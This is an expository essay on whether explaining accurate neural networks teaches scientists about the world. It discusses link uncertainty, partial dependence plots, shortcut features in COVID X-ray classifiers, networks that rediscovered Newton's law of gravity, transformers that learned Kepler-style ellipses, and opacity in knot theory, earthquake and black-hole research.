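Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score. Suppose a 50-bit description of a neuron assigns the neuron's recorded activity a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −100 − 50 = −150. Adding an exception for texts about boats takes 20 more bits and raises the probability to 2⁻⁹⁵, which lowers the score to −165, so the exception isn't worth adding. If it raised the probability to 2⁻⁶⁰ instead, the score would be −130, and the original description would need revising.

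These criteria can't settle every dispute. Accuracy and simplicity give little reason to prefer either formula for XOR, since both fit the answers perfectly and are about equally short. Unification might help, because an explanation is better if it accounts for several things with the same parts. If the network also used the neurons for "a OR b" in another task, that would favour the first formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that research on circuits does poorly on unification, because most studies explain one circuit at a time.

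Fruitfulness is also easier to accept as a sign of truth than simplicity is. A wrong explanation is unlikely to keep making correct new predictions, but a simple explanation may well be wrong, because training rewards a network for predicting well and may leave it with a complicated method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a method called compact proofs meets more of their criteria than SAEs or circuits do. It turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every possible input would prove the exact figure, but that usually takes far too long. An explanation that correctly identifies what the network ignores allows a much shorter proof, while a mistaken one gives a weak guarantee or none. The quality of an explanation then depends on the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee, not on whether anyone finds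 it satisfying. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

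## Does explaining an accurate model teach us about the world?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a neural network describes only the network, while scientists who train one on earthquake data or X-rays usually want to learn about earthquakes or lungs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) hope that interpreting such networks will give physicists concepts they could not have found alone. Whether it will depends on how the network relates to the world, and philosophers disagree about whether the network's complexity is the main difficulty.

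### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan has argued since 2019 that an opaque model can help people understand something if they have good evidence connecting the model to it. She thinks the main difficulty is a lack of such evidence, which she calls "link uncertainty", rather than the model's complexity. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) summarises her view that scientists can learn about the world with these models as long as they can assess this uncertainty.

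Suppose two equally complicated networks predict flu equally well, one from patients' symptoms and the other from their handwriting on the clinic's form. Doctors know how flu causes fever and coughing, so they could use the symptom network to learn, for example, how strongly a cough points to flu in someone without a fever. Nobody knows what connects flu to handwriting. The handwriting network might be responding to weakness, age, or the pens the clinic hands out in winter. Fully explaining how it works would show which pen strokes matter but not why they go with flu. On Sullivan's view, research on flu and handwriting would help us understand the connection more than a simpler network would.

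Sullivan doesn't require a network to work the way its target does. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026), she compares networks to highly idealised models, which can give "how-possibly" explanations. These describe a possible cause, which may not be the actual one.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart are stricter, holding that explaining why something happens requires identifying its actual cause. They think a how-possibly explanation gives at most a weaker kind of understanding, as Oh and Jin report. Someone with this weaker understanding knows a subject and sees connections within it, perhaps only statistical ones, but may be unable to explain anything.

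*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes Paul Humphreys's argument that opacity itself is an obstacle, because networks build their own representations, which people sometimes cannot translate into human terms. Ratti finds this too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important parts of the research. But he accepts that some errors are hard to foresee, as when a network detects cancer from non-medical information in an image.

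That example suggests a weakness in Sullivan's position. Doctors have excellent evidence that tumours show up on scans, but that evidence doesn't apply if the network responds to something else. Scientists have to find out what the network responds to before they can know which evidence they need, and complexity makes that harder. Complexity and link uncertainty are therefore not fully separate obstacles, though Sullivan seems right that removing the complexity would not remove the uncertainty.

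### Asking the whole network

For some questions, scientists can work out what connects a network to the world. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher, Laura, who uses records from Portuguese schools to study how language skills and maths skills are related. Grades run from 0 to 20. She starts with a straight line:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

If the true relationship is a straight line, each number describes something about the students. The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, the line predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with that grade, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in maths.

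Laura then trains a three-layer network on everything the records contain about each student, which cuts the average squared error on test cases from 16.0 to 8.9. But none of the network's weights has the kind of meaning that 0.77 has. Raising one weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that anyone can restore such meanings by studying a network's parts one at a time. Cammarata's later work makes this doubt less convincing for neurons. But Freiesleben and colleagues also propose an alternative that doesn't depend on it, which is to start with a question about the students and calculate the answer from the whole network's outputs.

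Laura might ask for the average maths grade of students who got 10 in Portuguese. If a network has the lowest squared error that any model could have, its output for a student is the average maths grade of all students with the same inputs. Averaging these outputs over the right group then answers the question:

average maths grade when Portuguese is 10 = average of m(x) over students with 10 in Portuguese

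Here m(x) is the network's prediction for a student with inputs x. Suppose 70% of the students with 10 in Portuguese have never failed a class, and the network predicts 10 in maths for them and 6 for the other 30%. Their average prediction is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Repeating the calculation for every Portuguese grade gives a curve called a conditional partial dependence plot.

The curve describes real students only if the network is close to the best possible predictor, the students come from the same population as the records, and the records include enough students at each grade. To calculate a margin of error, Laura also has to assume that her training method is right on average, which she cannot test. In the example, the margin was narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but wide outside that range, where there were few students. Most of the uncertainty came from the network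 rather than the averaging.

If Laura had plenty of maths grades on record, she could average them directly and would not need a network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their method when the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or has not happened yet.

The answer of 8.8 is also only an association, so it doesn't show whether lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. With stronger assumptions, we can use the same network to address that question. Suppose 15% of all students have failed a class. Weighting by the whole school's proportions gives 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 = 9.4. If past failure is the only thing that affects both grades, and maths skills don't affect Portuguese grades, then 9.4 estimates what the average maths grade would be if everyone had 10 in Portuguese. The network can't show that these assumptions hold. The calculation for vaccinating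 the whole town worked the same way.

### Reliable, faithful and still misleading

Scientists often want to know about mechanisms as well as averages. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it can never justify a claim about a mechanism by themselves. A reliable model only has to predict the outcomes, and a faithful explanation only has to match the model, so neither has to reflect how the world produces those outcomes.

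Oh and Jin begin with networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training, but explanations showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the explanations described the networks correctly. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the networks could tell them apart by signs of the source instead of signs of disease. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations presented markers and cloudy lungs in the same way, and a reader needed knowledge of X-rays to see that only cloudy lungs could be a symptom.

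Testing a network at new hospitals would not expose a misleading sign that accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose staff always position sick patients differently for an X-ray. A network that responds to position will then make the same predictions as one that responds to the lungs, no matter how many ordinary images researchers collect. Researchers could tell the two networks apart in a ward where staff position every patient the same way, but they would need to suspect that position mattered before they looked for such a ward.

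A network can also be right in every case, without relying on any misleading sign, and still not work like its target. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up (the XOR function again). In the usual wiring, current flows through one wire when only the first switch is up and through another when only the second is. A network might instead compute XOR by checking that at least one switch is up and then ruling out the case where both are. It would predict the light perfectly, and a faithful explanation of the network would describe these two steps, but nothing in the wiring corresponds to them. An electrician could discover the real arrangement by cutting one of the two wires, because the light would then come on in only one of the two switch positions that normally turn it on.

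Oh and Jin seem right about mechanisms, but their argument is weaker for effects, which they also count as part of the world's structure. If a network correctly predicts the light whenever an experimenter flips a switch, its predictions are right about what each switch does, whatever steps it uses to make them. How well a model's test accuracy supports conclusions about effects depends on whether the tests include such interventions.

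Understandable models can have this problem too, as the misleading formula for flu and vaccination showed. This fits Sullivan's view that the evidence linking a model to the world matters more than the model's complexity.

One response is to build known causes into a network from the start, so that a faithful explanation of the network will describe real causes. Oh and Jin reply that the causal structure then comes from the builders' assumptions, not from the model's reliability or the explanation's faithfulness. Experiments on planetary motion show how much such assumptions can contribute.

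### Recovering the law of gravity

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of NASA data giving the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals. They kept three more years of data for testing.

One component of the network computes a force from the distance and direction between two bodies and one adjustable number for each body. The design makes the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The program then adds the forces on each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration, following Newton's second law, F = ma. The number therefore serves as the body's mass, although the researchers supplied no masses. An earlier paper, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), pointed out that the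 parts of such a network correspond to forces and to their sum.

After training, the researchers used symbolic regression to look for a short formula. A program builds candidate formulas from variables, constants and operations (here addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), and keeps improving on the better ones. It scores a formula by how much accuracy it gains for its added complexity. The search is slow, because even ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten. Lemos and colleagues therefore didn't search for a formula for the orbits themselves, but only for one that matched 500 outputs of the force component. The best of more than 100 million candidates was Newton's law of gravity:

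force = G × M₁ × M₂ / r²

M₁ and M₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. The researchers then replaced the force component with the formula and re-estimated the masses. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%, and the formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network had.

### Accurate orbits without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. The network had 109 million parameters and no built-in physics. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

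To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task and tested it on the remaining cases. When they gave it the forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the other forces badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five different samples. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), doesn't include distance.

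For comparison, they tested a simple program that looked up the two most similar cases with known forces. It received the true masses, positions and velocities, and its predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison favours the simple program, which was given the planet's mass when the transformer was not. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the mass of a light planet, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but also needs a stronger pull to accelerate by the same amount. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass made no difference, and the predictions were still poor, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

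### What made the difference?

The network used by Lemos and colleagues could account for motion only through forces between pairs of bodies, so the researchers knew where to look for a law of force. The transformer had no such component. As Oh and Jin would point out, Lemos and colleagues supplied much of the structure themselves. But their design also allowed forces that fell with the cube of the distance or grew with distance, and only the data ruled these out. If scientists already know which parts a system has, an accurate network can help them find out how one of those parts behaves.

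Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer had failed. One reason was that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing at the start of training indicated that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Even after training, its internal map of space was so rough that a circular orbit appeared as a set of fuzzy clouds, which made distances hard to calculate.

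They therefore trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding small random errors during training so that mistakes would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions a transformer could use. Then they tested how well a weighted sum of its internal values could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse and the gravitational force. In this table, 1 means perfect recovery:

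| Positions available | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A standard approximation helps explain the result:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A transformer given only two positions can get the first two terms directly from its inputs, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. If it is given a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler would have done.

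The transformers with more positions also predicted more accurately, so a scientist who chose the best predictor would have ended up with Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces. The ellipses describe these orbits correctly, but they don't show what would happen if a passing star pulled on a planet. Liu and colleagues expect a network based on forces to work better in unfamiliar situations, though they did not test this. Recovering the force from a network's internal values doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, but a scientist studying an unknown law would not know how many it needs.

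### Allowing for causes that nobody recorded

Planetary motion is a favourable case because the Sun's gravity accounts for nearly all of it. Medical records often lack important causes, just as the town's records lacked age. Rudin's group had already measured the importance of variables across many good models, and has now extended this approach to data with missing causes. The new method gives a range for how much a variable could matter.

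In the vaccination example, the best model without age predicts that 5.6% of unvaccinated people and 8.2% of vaccinated people will fall ill. In fact, 11% of the town would fall ill if nobody were vaccinated, and 5.5% would if everybody were. A causal model that predicts these two rates is slightly worse at forecasting illness in the town as it is, with an average squared error about 2.8% higher. A Rashomon set that includes every model within 3% of the lowest error therefore contains the causal model, along with many false ones.

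Across the models in that set, the effect of vaccination ranges from cutting the risk by about 6 percentage points to raising it by about 11. The true effect, a cut of 5.5 points, is within the range. The range is too wide to show whether the vaccine helps, but someone with only those two columns should be unsure. If vaccination had cut the risk in every model in the set, that would have been much better evidence that the vaccine helps. That conclusion could still have been wrong if the missing causes were strong enough to put the true model outside the set. The records can't show how strong those causes are, so choosing the tolerance also requires outside knowledge.

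### Evidence from outside the model

The evidence scientists need depends on what they want to claim. To claim an association, they can test the model on new cases from the same population. To claim a causal effect, they need an experiment, or good reason to think they have recorded all the important common causes. To claim a mechanism, they need evidence about the steps between cause and effect, such as what happens when someone cuts a wire.

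A neural network can help scientists decide what to test, even if nobody understands how it produces its outputs. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that this opacity matters when scientists treat the outputs as findings, but not when they use the outputs as hints and justify the resulting claim in another way.

Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was related to a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements mattered most, which helped mathematicians guess a formula. They found knots that didn't fit the formula, revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be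 just as valid if the network had been wrong about most knots.

Earthquakes are a harder case because nobody can prove a theory about them. A neural network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Researchers then found that three measures of stress in the ground, which the theory had not used, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede considers this an advance in theory, justified by its fit with known physics and its better predictions. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's AUC with a two-parameter logistic regression that used only the distance from the fault rupture and how far the fault had slipped. The network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that aftershock locations depend on those three measures of stress.

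Astronomers who image black holes can't experiment on them, and their radio data are so sparse that many different images would fit. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) would trust an opaque machine-learning method for this only if other methods independently checked its results. With such checks, they see little need to explain the method.

They are more worried about simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Physicists don't fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others, and any network that learns from them could reproduce their errors. Explaining such a network would at best show what it had learned from the simulations, and astronomers would still need observations to check whether the real gas behaves that way.
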